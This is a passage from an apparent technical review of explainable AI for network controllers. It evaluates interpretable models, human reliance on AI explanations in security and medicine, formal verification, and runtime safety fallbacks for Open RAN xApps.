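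Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested decision trees as controllers in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*. Their framework, Metis, converts a trained neural network into a decision tree. They applied it to several systems, including Pensieve, which chooses the bitrate of each four-second piece of a video. Metis first records the network's decisions in the situations the network encounters. When the tree's mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations, the network takes over, and Metis adds the network's decisions to the tree's training data.

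Metis then selects training examples according to how much a bad decision would cost. The chance of selecting a decision in situation *s* is proportional to

$$V(s)-\min_{a'}Q(s,a').$$

*V*(*s*) is the expected total reward if the network keeps choosing the actions, and *Q*(*s*, *a′*) is the expected total reward if action *a′* comes first. Suppose the video buffer is nearly empty, *V* is 20 and the worst action would reduce the reward to 2. With a comfortable buffer, the figures might be 30 and 28. The differences are 18 and 2, so the dangerous situation appears nine times as often in the tree's training data. Training for plain accuracy, as in the *EXPLORA* test, would give both mistakes equal weight.

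Finally, Metis prunes the tree. Pensieve's tree could have up to 1,000 leaves (final decisions), and pruning it to 200 reduced performance by less than 0.6%. The trees for Pensieve and for AuTO, which schedules data flows, performed within 2% of the original neural networks, made decisions up to 27 times faster and used up to 156 times fewer resources. Meng and colleagues tested Pensieve on recordings from real mobile and broadband networks, and AuTO on 16 servers and one switch.

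Because the tree replaces the neural network, an engineer who reads it sees the rules that run. This avoids the problem of a surrogate matching a model's outputs for the wrong reasons. But the tree has 200 leaves, so an engineer can follow a single decision through it but would struggle to predict its overall behaviour. The published diagram shows only the top four layers.

Fiandrino and colleagues object that Metis suits controllers that make one simple choice, such as a bitrate, whereas RAN agents set several things at once. In their tests, trees for such combined actions grew too large, and pruned trees generalized poorly. This is a better argument than the one based on imitation scores. However, AuTO includes an agent that sets the priority, rate limit and path of each long flow, so combined actions do not seem to rule out trees.

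A loss of accuracy in RAN data does appear in work by Al-Hameed, Qazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Constrained Federated Additive Models for O-RAN SLA-Risk Prediction*. Their models predict whether a slice will miss its service targets in the next 2.5 seconds. They used federated learning on emulated data from seven base stations and compared a black-box neural network with additive models of the form

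$$f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_j g_j(x_j).$$

Each function *gⱼ* is a curve that shows how one KPI changes the predicted risk, and the model adds these curves and a constant. One version also fixes the direction of the curves where the physics is clear, so that a better radio channel, for example, can never raise the predicted risk.

| Model | AUC | Pairs in the wrong order | Curve steps against the physics | Data sent during training |
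|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.973 | 2.7% | No curves | 10.75 MB |
| Additive | 0.943 | 5.7% | 65% | 6.14 MB |
| Additive, directions fixed | 0.901 | 9.9% | 0% | 2.15 MB |

AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that misses its targets than to one that meets them. The model with fixed directions therefore ranks nearly four times as many pairs incorrectly as the black box. It also scored lower on a scheduling rule that was not in the training data, with an AUC of 0.887 against the black box's 0.965.

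The additive model without fixed directions wrongly learned that a better channel increases the risk. Al-Hameed and colleagues attribute such errors to correlations between KPIs. Because the model is readable, an engineer can see the error, but the black box may contain similar errors that nobody can see.

The accuracy loss in this study is real, but other interpretable models might lose less. Unlike a small decision tree, an additive model cannot represent a KPI whose effect depends on another, such as high demand that causes trouble only when the channel is poor. Al-Hameed and colleagues also dismiss post-hoc explanations because they need too much computation to run at the speed of xApps. The 8.1 ms cycle in *XAI-on-RAN* contradicts this, at least on an A100.

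### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether trees are too weak to divide capacity among slices, researchers would have to give a tree the same KPIs as the agent and let it control the same cells under the same traffic. They would then compare throughput, delay and lost packets, not how often the tree agrees with the agent. Both controllers need equally careful tuning, because a hastily built tree would make the agent look better than it is. The researchers should also try several kinds of interpretable model, keep each one small enough for engineers to read, and report the delay and computing needs of each controller and any explainer.

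Tests in a second network matter too, because some of a complex model's extra accuracy may come from shortcuts. Such comparisons are still unusual. *From Data to Deployment* (Kabeer, Nordin and Lau, 2026) reviewed 72 studies of data-driven network optimization and found that 45 evaluated their methods offline. The studies assessed prediction accuracy more consistently than how the resulting decisions affected the network. The review also found that a method's effectiveness depends on the objective, the data and the available computing, as well as the model's complexity.

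Until better comparisons exist, operators have little reason to assume either that they need a complex controller or that an interpretable one will perform as well. The measured loss in bitrate selection is small enough to make the decision tree the obvious first choice. When predicting missed service targets, operators have to weigh the interpretable model's additional errors against the benefit of engineers being able to inspect it.

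### Which decisions allow a live explanation

A live explanation has to be ready before the next decision. The measurements above suggest the following division.

| Control loop | Possible live | Only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 ms | The rules that a small interpretable model applied | Most explanations of complex models |
| 10 ms to 1 s | Attention or Integrated Gradients on fast hardware; rough SHAP scores in the slower part of the range | Exact scores for 20 KPIs; summaries of an agent's behaviour |
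| Above 1 s | More stable SHAP scores; short written explanations; exact scores if there are few inputs or several seconds to spare | Exact scores for 30 KPIs, unless the decision can wait for hours |

In the two faster loops, only a program can use a live explanation. For people to examine those decisions, the operator has to store the inputs and model version and explain selected decisions later.

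An agent that acts every 250 ms makes 345,600 decisions a day. Storing 20 KPIs per decision, at four bytes each, takes only about 28 MB a day. Computing exact scores to explain a decision takes 10.5 seconds, so one processor can explain about 8,200 decisions a day, or 2.4% of the total. Complaints and alarms are a sensible guide to which decisions to explain, but they will miss bad decisions that nobody has noticed. A small random sample would catch some of those.

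## Whether explanations improve operators' judgement

Even a faithful, timely explanation affects a network only when someone acts on it. Premise 4 is that people who read the explanation rely on the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The premise concerns decisions slow enough for a person to review, such as whether an alert is a real attack or whether to apply a recommended change to a cell.

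### Trust, reliance and calibration

Afroogh and colleagues define trust as psychological confidence in a system and reliance as practical dependence on it. An engineer may distrust a model but follow it because the night shift is short-staffed, or trust it but overrule it because company rules require a second opinion. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to measure reliance by recording what people do with the model's outputs.

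To judge whether trust is calibrated, researchers need to know which outputs were correct. Suppose a model gives 100 yes-or-no answers, 80 of them correct, and an engineer accepts 80. The acceptance rate matches the model's accuracy even if the engineer accepted 15 of the 20 wrong answers and rejected 15 of the 80 correct ones. In that case only 70 of the final decisions are right, whereas accepting every answer would have given 80. Researchers call the acceptance of wrong outputs overreliance, and the overall acceptance rate can fail to reveal it.

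The questionnaire study *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* found that people's trust in a system was more strongly associated with how accurate they believed it to be than with how well they felt they understood it. An explanation could strengthen either belief without making the system more accurate.

### What security analysts say they would accept

In a security operations centre (SOC), analysts judge alerts about possible attacks and rarely have time for all of them. In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) cite an average of 3,832 alerts a day, of which analysts ignore 62%. Over three months, they surveyed 248 SOC professionals on four continents and interviewed 24. They report that participants were willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence.

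Rastogi and colleagues conclude that explanations suited to the analyst's role and situation can make AI considerably more useful in a SOC. The same finding could also be a warning, since an analyst who accepts a less accurate output because of its explanation may be overrelying on it. The study doesn't establish overreliance either, because it recorded what analysts said they would accept and didn't test whether they would accept wrong outputs.

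The evidence for the finding is also weak. The paper gives no survey percentage for it, and the clearest support is one analyst's remark that extra information which was "60%" accurate would still save time in about 60% of cases. The analyst expected to learn from experience which cases those were. The time saving depends on this, because an analyst who can't tell the accurate 60% from the rest has to check every case and saves little time.

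The interviews are more informative about what analysts want to read. During triage, the first quick sorting of alerts, analysts looked for indicators such as a known malicious domain, and for the next step to take. They rarely mentioned using graphs of feature contributions. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of a failed login as "admin", for which a feature attribution highlights the words "invalid user". They recommend explaining that the same address has tried to log in to several machines, that "admin" is not a valid user on this one, and that the pattern matches a known attack campaign. An analyst can look up all three claims, although, as with cell 12, they are about the network and not the model.

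Rastogi and colleagues also propose a curve on which trust rises with the detail in an explanation, peaks, and then falls when there is too much. They based it on trust and complexity scores that they derived from the interviews. The 20 scores they published do not show the fall, as trust averages 4.8 out of 10 for explanations of low complexity, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high. The fall may appear in the data they left out to save space. Even a well-supported curve would only show which explanations analysts trust most, and these may not be the ones that lead to the best decisions.

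A small pilot by Rastogi and colleagues recorded how analysts behaved when judging ten alerts with either basic explanations or ones adapted to their role. The adapted explanations cut the average time per alert from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. Analysts' trust matched the model's stated confidence 82% of the time with adapted explanations and 64% with basic ones. The researchers call this measure "trust accuracy", but if a model is confident and wrong, an analyst whose trust matches its confidence will be wrong too. They do not report how many alerts the analysts judged correctly.

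### Four ways to explain a security alert

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) measured correct decisions. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives, seeing four alerts with each of four styles of explanation. The confidence display used bars and colours to show the AI's estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct. The written rationale gave two or three sentences of reasoning. The counterfactual panel showed what would have changed the AI's recommendation, sometimes with sliders for trying other values. The combined version showed a confidence bar with a rationale that participants could open beneath it.

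| Measure | Confidence display | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Confidence and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Mental workload, from 0 to 100 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Self-reported trust, from 0 to 100 | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

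The 24 participants each judged four alerts per style, so each style accounts for 96 decisions. The gap between the two best styles is about four decisions, which Rajhans found was not statistically significant. Both did significantly better than the confidence display but demanded more mental effort. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* mentions other studies in which explanations, particularly several types at once, increased cognitive load or slowed people down.

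Participants always received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four styles is better than a recommendation alone. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI was right, or give separate results for the cases in which it was wrong. The combined version may have helped people overrule bad advice, or it may only have led them to follow good advice more often.

The paper's "trust calibration" scores come from a questionnaire, and a higher score only means more trust. The paper also counts any decision changed after reading the explanation as "justified", even a change from right to wrong. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but warns that the sample is small and the tasks are simulated.

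Neither study tested engineers in a network operations centre, who deal mostly with faults and congestion. The larger controlled experiments come from medicine, manufacturing and online studies with lay people. Their results may not fully apply to network operations, because an engineer can often confirm a diagnosis by running another test, while a participant in an experiment usually has only the information on the screen.

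### The average effect of adding an explanation

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of people doing classification tasks. People who received an AI's answer with an explanation did better than people who worked alone by 0.52 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the explained AI would outperform about 70% of the people who worked alone.

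This comparison doesn't show what the explanation contributed, because the AI's answer alone would have helped. Haag also compared people given both the answer and the explanation with people given only the answer, 7,706 participants in all. Those given the explanation did better by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. On the same assumption, the average person with an explanation outperforms about 54% of those without one, where 50% would mean no effect.

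Even that may be too high, because the effect was 0.05 and statistically insignificant in the studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference, which is a reason to be cautious about Rajhans's ranking of styles. However, Haag compared different studies, while Rajhans tested the same people with every style.

Individual experiments vary around this small average. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right in 82.5% of cases when working alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a heatmap also highlighted the areas the AI had used. The extra gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*,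 Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) found that explanations helped 4,302 online participants classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal.

However, overall accuracy only partly tests premise 4, because it combines the cases in which people followed correct advice with those in which they overruled wrong advice. An explanation can raise overall accuracy by making people agree with the AI more often, even if they also accept more of its errors.

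### What people do when the advice is wrong

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that tested how wrong AI advice affects diagnosis. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for a diagnosis. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with heatmaps of the chest X-rays.

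The researchers had also trained models to be biased, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The heatmaps exposed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as the low bone density common in old age, but they did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

A SOC analyst who sees TTL ranked first beside an alert is in a similar position to the clinicians. The analyst has minutes to decide and doesn't have the extra tests that helped researchers recognise the TTL shortcut.

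Explanations can also reduce overreliance. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with people doing their own jobs. At a Siemens factory, 48 workers inspected images of circuit boards for defects. In the United States, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from an AI, and a randomly chosen group in each experiment also saw heatmaps.

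| Group | Correct AI outputs followed | Wrong AI outputs overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% |

The factory result matches the prediction from premise 4. With heatmaps, workers followed more of the correct outputs and overruled more of the wrong ones, without taking longer. Radiologists with heatmaps also followed more of the correct outputs, but they overruled fewer of the wrong ones. Their overall performance still improved, as the factory workers' did, rising from 79.1% to 83.8% on a measure that gives equal weight to patients with and without lesions.

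The drop among radiologists is uncertain. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for it in the main text, and, judging by its error rates, the AI was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays. The factory AI was also wrong on only five of 200 images. Even a large experiment can therefore offer few chances to see whether people catch the AI's errors.

The results probably differ partly because the factory workers could check the AI's advice more easily than the radiologists could. The factory heatmap marked places where a board differed from a faultless one, and a worker who looked there could usually see whether a component was missing. A lung lesion is often small and easily overlooked, so a radiologist who looks at the marked area may still be unsure and defer to the AI. The factory workers also had a more accurate AI.

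*AI-enhanced collective intelligence* cites conflicting findings on explanations. In one study, explanations made people accept more recommendations whether or not they were correct. Another study used a cost-benefit framework and found situations in which explanations reduced overreliance. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, an explanation should help when it makes an error easy to spot. An engineer can check the claim "Someone changed the antenna tilt at 17:55" in seconds, whereas a ranking of 20 KPIs takes effort to read and the engineer still has to work out whether the diagnosis is right.

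*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, identifies conditions in which the effort may not seem worthwhile. It found 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, including one in which explanations helped people accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. But three of the 11 also reported problems with reliance, such as overreliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or people were short of time, as SOC analysts are on most days.

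Designers can make the problem worse by pursuing the wrong goal. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) lists increasing acceptance and revealing erroneous reasoning among the purposes of explanation. An explanation can serve both purposes only if the output is correct. When the output is wrong, a vendor that selects explanations by users' trust ratings will tend to choose acceptance.

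### Novices and experts

In Rajhans's experiment, novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically, while professionals preferred explanations that were more structured or that they could manipulate. Rajhans still recommends written rationales as the main explanation for junior analysts, with counterfactuals as the next step. Written rationales were the quickest to use, which helps beginners, but they were also the style beginners were most inclined to believe.

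In the SOC interviews, analysts with more than three years of experience often found basic attack descriptions and step-by-step guidance unnecessary, but thought this material could teach newcomers as a colleague would. Rastogi and colleagues warn that first-line analysts could blindly trust an authoritative-looking explanation they do not fully understand, while senior analysts might ignore advice whose explanation seems too simple. If so, showing every analyst the same explanation could cause both problems.

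Heatmaps can mislead even experienced people. The radiologists averaged 13.5 years of experience in their field, yet they overruled fewer of the AI's wrong outputs when they saw heatmaps. But when Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers who had no experience of it, heatmaps improved their performance by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. Almost anyone can see a missing component once a heatmap highlights it. In these experiments, people's ability to check the advice seems to have mattered at least as much as their expertise.

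Practice might improve or worsen the results. Rajhans's participants saw each explanation style only four times, whereas a SOC analyst might use one for years and learn where it misleads. An analyst might also stop reading explanations after months without noticing an error. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to what people learn through practice.

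### How a successful trial can hide harm

Suppose a model labels each alert as an attack or harmless, and staff either accept the label or reverse it. Because there are only two labels, reversing a wrong one always gives the right answer. Without explanations, staff catch 50% of the model's errors and wrongly overrule 5% of its correct outputs. With explanations, they agree with the model more often, catching 30% of the errors and overruling 2% of the correct outputs. If *a* is the model's accuracy, *c* the share of errors caught and *o* the share of correct outputs overruled, the accuracy of the model and staff together is

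$$T=a(1-o)+(1-a)c.$$

The operator runs a trial in normal conditions, where the model is right 90% of the time. Later, new equipment and new kinds of traffic lower its accuracy to 70%, so it is wrong on 300 of every 1,000 alerts instead of 100. This difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in is called distribution shift.

| Model accuracy | Explanations | Correct outputs overruled | Model errors accepted | Right decisions |
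|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | No | 45 | 50 | 905 (90.5%) |
| 90% | Yes | 18 | 70 | 912 (91.2%) |
| 70% | No | 35 | 150 | 815 (81.5%) |
| 70% | Yes | 14 | 210 | 776 (77.6%) |

The operator introduces the explanations because the trial shows a gain of seven correct decisions per 1,000. After the shift, the explanations reduce correct decisions by 39 per 1,000. The staff behave as they did in the trial, but the model now makes three times as many errors for them to catch. In the trial, staff had already accepted 70 errors with explanations and 50 without, but the overall accuracy did not show this difference.

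The difference that explanations make to the total is

$$0.03a-0.20(1-a)=0.23a-0.20,$$

which is zero when *a* is about 87%. Above that accuracy explanations help, and below it they do harm. The break-even point depends heavily on how people respond. With the radiologists' rates from Senoner and colleagues, it is about 42%, so heatmaps would raise the share of right decisions with almost any usable model. With the factory workers' rates there is no break-even point, because heatmaps improved both kinds of decision.

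Real staff might not keep the same rates after a shift. If they notice a run of errors, they may become more sceptical and catch more. But they must first find out that the model was wrong, and an attack that everyone has accepted as harmless may stay hidden for months.

Overall accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. In the normal conditions of the trial, explanations prevent 27 wrongful overrules but lead operators to accept 20 more model errors. If an accepted error does, on average, more than 1.35 times as much harm as a wrongful overrule, the explanations do more harm than good even before conditions change.

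Some published trials could not have detected such harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, a limitation the paper acknowledges. A participant in such a trial could get a perfect score by accepting all the advice without reading it.

An operator can avoid this by including wrong outputs on purpose and counting how many staff catch. At the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), about 90 wrong outputs in each group would be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 30%. Detecting the difference between 90.5% and 91.2% in overall accuracy would take about 27,000 decisions in each group. Both figures assume independent decisions, so a trial in which the same few people judge many alerts would need more. The wrong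 outputs should also include errors from unfamiliar conditions, because staff who recognise the model's everyday mistakes may still miss those that follow a change in the network.

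## Why an explained controller can still be unsafe

Premise 5 is that a controller with good explanations and human supervision stays safe in conditions nobody has seen yet. Human supervision cannot contribute much in control loops that run too fast for people. Xiao and colleagues warn that an explainable model can still be untrustworthy, and that people may trust it too much. They cite radio models whose maps of internal activity looked interpretable, but which relied too heavily on signal power and performed much worse under realistic impairments.

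### One requirement, every state

Let *S* be the set of all states the network may enter. A state is everything the controller measures at one moment, such as loads, buffer sizes and signal strengths. In state *s*, the controller chooses the action π(*s*). A safety requirement *R* has the form

$$\text{for all } s\in S:\quad \pi(s)\ \text{satisfies}\ R \text{ in } s.$$

For example, *R* might reserve at least 10 of a cell's 50 blocks of radio capacity for the emergency services. The statement is false if the controller leaves them only nine blocks in even one state, however rare.

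An explanation of one decision covers one state. A surrogate covers more states, but its fidelity is only an average over the recorded ones. Suppose engineers read a surrogate tree with 99% fidelity and find every rule in it safe. At one decision every 250 ms, or 345,600 a day, the tree mispredicts the controller's action about 3,456 times a day. The controller's actions in those cases may all be harmless, but the engineers cannot tell from the tree. Fewer than one misprediction a day would require a fidelity above 99.9997%.

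The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Recorded traffic contains many ordinary evenings and few failures of a neighbouring cell, so the tree was trained on the fewest examples of the agent's behaviour in the states that matter most for safety.

Premise 5 is stronger when an interpretable tree runs the network itself. Each leaf covers a set of states and gives one action, so a program can check the requirement leaf by leaf. For the 200-leaf tree that Meng's group extracted from the video controller Pensieve, 200 checks would cover every state. This works for requirements about single decisions, such as a minimum number of blocks. A limit on delay is harder to check because delay depends on a series of decisions and on how the network responds to them.

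### What a day without failures proves

An operator could ignore explanations and simply count failures. If each decision fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* decisions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac3n.$$

A day of 345,600 decisions without a failure is still consistent with a failure rate of about 9 per million, or three failures a day on average. Showing that the agent fails at most once a year on average would take three years without a failure, or about 26 hours without one in 1,000 cells at once.

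The calculation is valid only if decisions are independent and conditions are stable, and neither is true in a network. Each action changes the state that the agent observes next, so failures tend to come in runs. If a bad state lasts a minute, the day contains 1,440 separate trials instead of 345,600. The same formula then allows three bad minutes a day, or about 720 bad decisions. Tests on 1,000 cells are not independent either if all the cells run the same model and receive the same faulty update. Conditions also change, so good results on a quiet Tuesday are poor evidence of how the controller will perform on New Year's Eve. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which agents trained in a simulator did worse when the distribution of users shifted.

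### Conflicts between well-explained applications

A controller that is safe on its own may be unsafe when it runs alongside another. In *PACIFISTA*, Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) ran two control applications (xApps) on an Open RAN testbed with 50 blocks of capacity. One maximized the throughput of a mobile broadband slice, and the other saved energy by giving the slice few blocks. Running alone, the first delivered a median of about 4 Mbit/s, and the second kept the slice to about five blocks. When they ran together, the allocation swung back and forth. The slice got about half the throughput it had with the first xApp alone, and used more blocks than with the second alone.

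An engineer who asked for an explanation of every step could learn that the first xApp added blocks because throughput was low, and that the second removed blocks because the slice was using many. Both explanations could be faithful. But if neither model took the other xApp's decisions as input, neither explanation would mention the other xApp, and the engineer would have to compare the two explanations to find the cause.

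The O-RAN Alliance classifies conflicts by how visible they are. In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter, which a program can detect by comparing their requests. In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters whose effects on each other are observable. In an implicit conflict, nobody can observe the connection, so detecting it requires data on how the applications behave. Brach del Prever and colleagues profile each application in a test environment and use the results to predict conflicts before deployment. They found that even xApps with similar goals could reduce users' throughput by 16%. The severity depends on conditions. For example, a throughput maximizer also uses few blocks when demand is low, so a test at low load could miss its conflict with the energy saver.

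Some conflicts between xApps are not worth resolving. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) simulated four xApps and weighed the cost of each intervention against its benefit. Its method intervened in 19.8% of the conflict episodes, postponed a decision in 66.8% and tolerated the rest. By the paper's own measure, each intervention yielded 3.9 times as much utility as it did under a rule of always intervening. Explanations can also help after a problem has occurred, and Lu and colleagues describe a method that combines Shapley scores with estimates of causal effects to work out which application made a KPI worse.

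### Proof by solver

Verification checks a controller's behaviour against a stated requirement, and in its strictest form proves that the requirement holds in every state. Checking the states one at a time is impractical because 20 KPIs with ten levels each give 10²⁰ combinations, which would take 32 million years at 10 microseconds per state. A solver instead treats the neural network as a system of equations and searches for a state that breaks the requirement. It either finds one, which the engineers can examine, or proves that none exists.

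*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applied a tool called whiRL 2.0 to the learned controllers Pensieve, Aurora and DeepRM. Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data, and DeepRM assigns computing jobs to processors and memory.

One requirement for Aurora is that it eventually raises its rate if network conditions stay excellent. The solver searches for a chain of *k* successive states, starting from any state, in which conditions are excellent and Aurora does not raise the rate. If no such chain exists, an endless one cannot exist either, because it would contain a chain of length *k*. Checking *k* = 2 was enough to prove this requirement.

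| Controller | Requirement | Result | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | In lasting excellent conditions, eventually send faster | Proved | A few seconds |
| Aurora | In lasting poor conditions, eventually send more slowly | Proved | About 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve | With slow downloads and little video in reserve, lower the quality | Proved for downloads of 4 to 15 seconds | About 20 minutes |
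| DeepRM | With no free resources, prefer to wait | Disproved | A few seconds |

Earlier work had found individual states in which DeepRM failed to wait. The solver proved that whenever the queue contains identical jobs, DeepRM ranks starting the second job above waiting, however busy the processors and memory are. The failures were therefore its normal behaviour, which an attribution score for one of these decisions could not have established.

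Amir and colleagues also trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until their average rewards were similar to the original's. The solver then searched for conditions in which a copy would fail to slow down. Some copies failed when the recent ratios of data sent to data received varied by a factor of two or more, while for others the absolute size of the ratios mattered. So controllers that earn similar average rewards in training can fail in different circumstances.

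The main obstacle is size. Aurora has a single hidden layer of 48 neurons, each either active or inactive for a given input, so there are up to 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) combinations, although a good solver rules out most of them without examining each one. The second Aurora requirement needed a proof over five steps, which involves five copies of the network.

According to Lu and colleagues, direct verification of neural xApps is less developed than verification of simplified models of them. They cite a study of how an xApp that switches cells off balances energy savings against service availability. The study verified a model of the xApp's behaviour, not its trained weights, so an engineer still has to check whether the model behaves like the xApp, as with surrogates.

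### Faster bounds and weaker guarantees

Bound propagation is a quicker way to get a proof. It passes a whole range of inputs through the neural network, layer by layer, and computes a range certain to contain every possible output. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026), a paper on control systems in general, describes it as a scalable alternative to exact verification, which is difficult for deeper neural networks and many states.

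Bound propagation can compute a range that is wider than the true one. Suppose part of a controller computes *x* − *x* for a load *x* between 0 and 1. The result is always 0, but bound propagation treats the two terms as separate ranges and obtains −1 to 1. A requirement that the result stay within 0.1 of zero would then appear to fail. Splitting the load into 50 equal parts narrows the range to −0.02 to 0.02 for each part, which is enough to prove the requirement holds, but takes 50 times as many calculations.

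*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) uses this technique during training. It builds on Orca, a learned congestion controller that adjusts how much data a sender may have in transit. Random noise of at most 5% in the delay measurements could make Orca send far too little on a link with free capacity. C3 requires the amount in transit not to grow when recent delays have all been long, and not to shrink when they have all been short. At each training step, it computes what share of the possible outputs meets this requirement. This share makes up a quarter of the reward, and the usual measure of performance makes up the rest.

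In tests, C3 cut the 95th-percentile delay by 7% to 78%, depending on the link. It obtained a full proof on 50% to 66% of the time steps for long delays and on 62% to 71% for short ones, well above Orca's rates, but this still left 29% to 50% of steps without a full proof. The proofs also don't cover all *s*, because each one varies only the delay and keeps the other measurements at their current values.

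Probabilistic methods go further and bound how often a requirement fails. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) considers a conflict between an xApp that raises transmission power to improve coverage and another that lowers it to save energy. It uses one such method, conformal prediction, to decide whether received signal strength is at risk. Conformal prediction generally collects the errors of past forecasts, then adds a margin to new forecasts that is large enough to have covered, say, 95% of those errors. If future cases resemble past ones, the margin will cover about 95% of future errors too.

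*On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) notes that probabilistic methods scale better than solvers but give less rigorous results. If an agent makes 345,600 decisions a day, a 95% guarantee allows 17,280 exceptions. The guarantee also depends on stable conditions, as the count of failure-free days did.

### A safe fallback during operation

An operator can also leave the learned controller unverified and restrict what it can do. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a monitor watches the network and switches control to a simple fallback when the network nears the edge of a safe region. Engineers verify only the fallback and the switching rule, which are both small and predictable. Al-Eryani considers this close to the only practical option in a control loop that runs too fast for explanations.

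The monitor must switch to the fallback early enough to keep delay within the limit. In the congested cell described earlier, delay grew by 83 ms every second. Suppose the limit is 100 ms, the monitor checks every 250 ms, and the fallback takes another half second to take effect. Delay can then rise by 0.75 × 83 ≈ 62 ms after a check that didn't trigger the switch, so the threshold has to be 38 ms. A lower threshold is safer but gives up more of the learned controller's benefit. The fallback must also be able to reduce the delay. That cell was receiving more traffic than it could carry, so dividing its capacity differently would only have moved the delay from some users to others.

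A simpler guard checks each action before the network carries it out. Suppose an xApp proposes 8 blocks for a slice and the guard raises this to the minimum of 10. An explanation of the xApp's choice then describes an action the network never took. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recording both the proposed and the executed action and training the agent on the consequences of the executed one.

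Such a guard guarantees the number of blocks but not the service the slice receives. If the slice needs 4 Mbit/s and each block carries 0.5 Mbit/s, 10 blocks are enough. If poor radio conditions reduce the rate to 0.1 Mbit/s per block, the same 10 blocks still meet the guard's condition but carry only 1 Mbit/s, a quarter of what the slice needs.

### The slice-verifier

Soundrarajan and colleagues argue that explainability alone does not guarantee reliable operation and propose a check fast enough to run beside an xApp. They tested it on data from the *EXPLORA* experiments, in which agents divide capacity among three slices every 250 ms. One slice is for fast mobile broadband, one for large numbers of simple devices such as sensors, and one for traffic that needs very short delays.

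The slice-verifier uses decision trees to predict a user's slice from the user's KPIs (bitrate, packets sent and buffer size). The operator already knows the correct slice and can check the prediction against it. The idea is that a trained agent treats each slice in a characteristic way, so a wrong prediction may indicate that the agent or the network has departed from what the agent learned.

The trees were correct in 82% of cases for the agent that prioritises high throughput and 91% for the one that prioritises short buffers, compared with about 33% for random guessing among three slices. The data contained few samples for the throughput agent, so the researchers used a generative model to increase them to 10,000. The 82% therefore partly measures the trees' accuracy on artificial examples, which imitate the original ones and are a poor test of unfamiliar conditions.

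These accuracies are too low to treat each wrong prediction as an alarm. With ten users and four checks a second, 82% accuracy produces about seven wrong predictions a second in normal operation. A change in the error rate would be a more useful alarm. If the trees are normally wrong in about 18 of every 100 cases and that number suddenly rises to 40, something has probably changed.

Soundrarajan and colleagues conclude from the high accuracy that the agents operate robustly. The test doesn't justify that conclusion, because the accuracy only measures how distinguishable the slices are. Suppose an agent always starves the low-delay slice, so that its packets wait 50 ms when the contract allows 10 ms. The slice's buffers would be unusually full, and trees trained on this agent could identify the slice's users every time. The verifier would score 100% even though the operator broke the contract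 in every interval. The verifier could also raise an alarm over a new kind of traffic that the agent was handling well.

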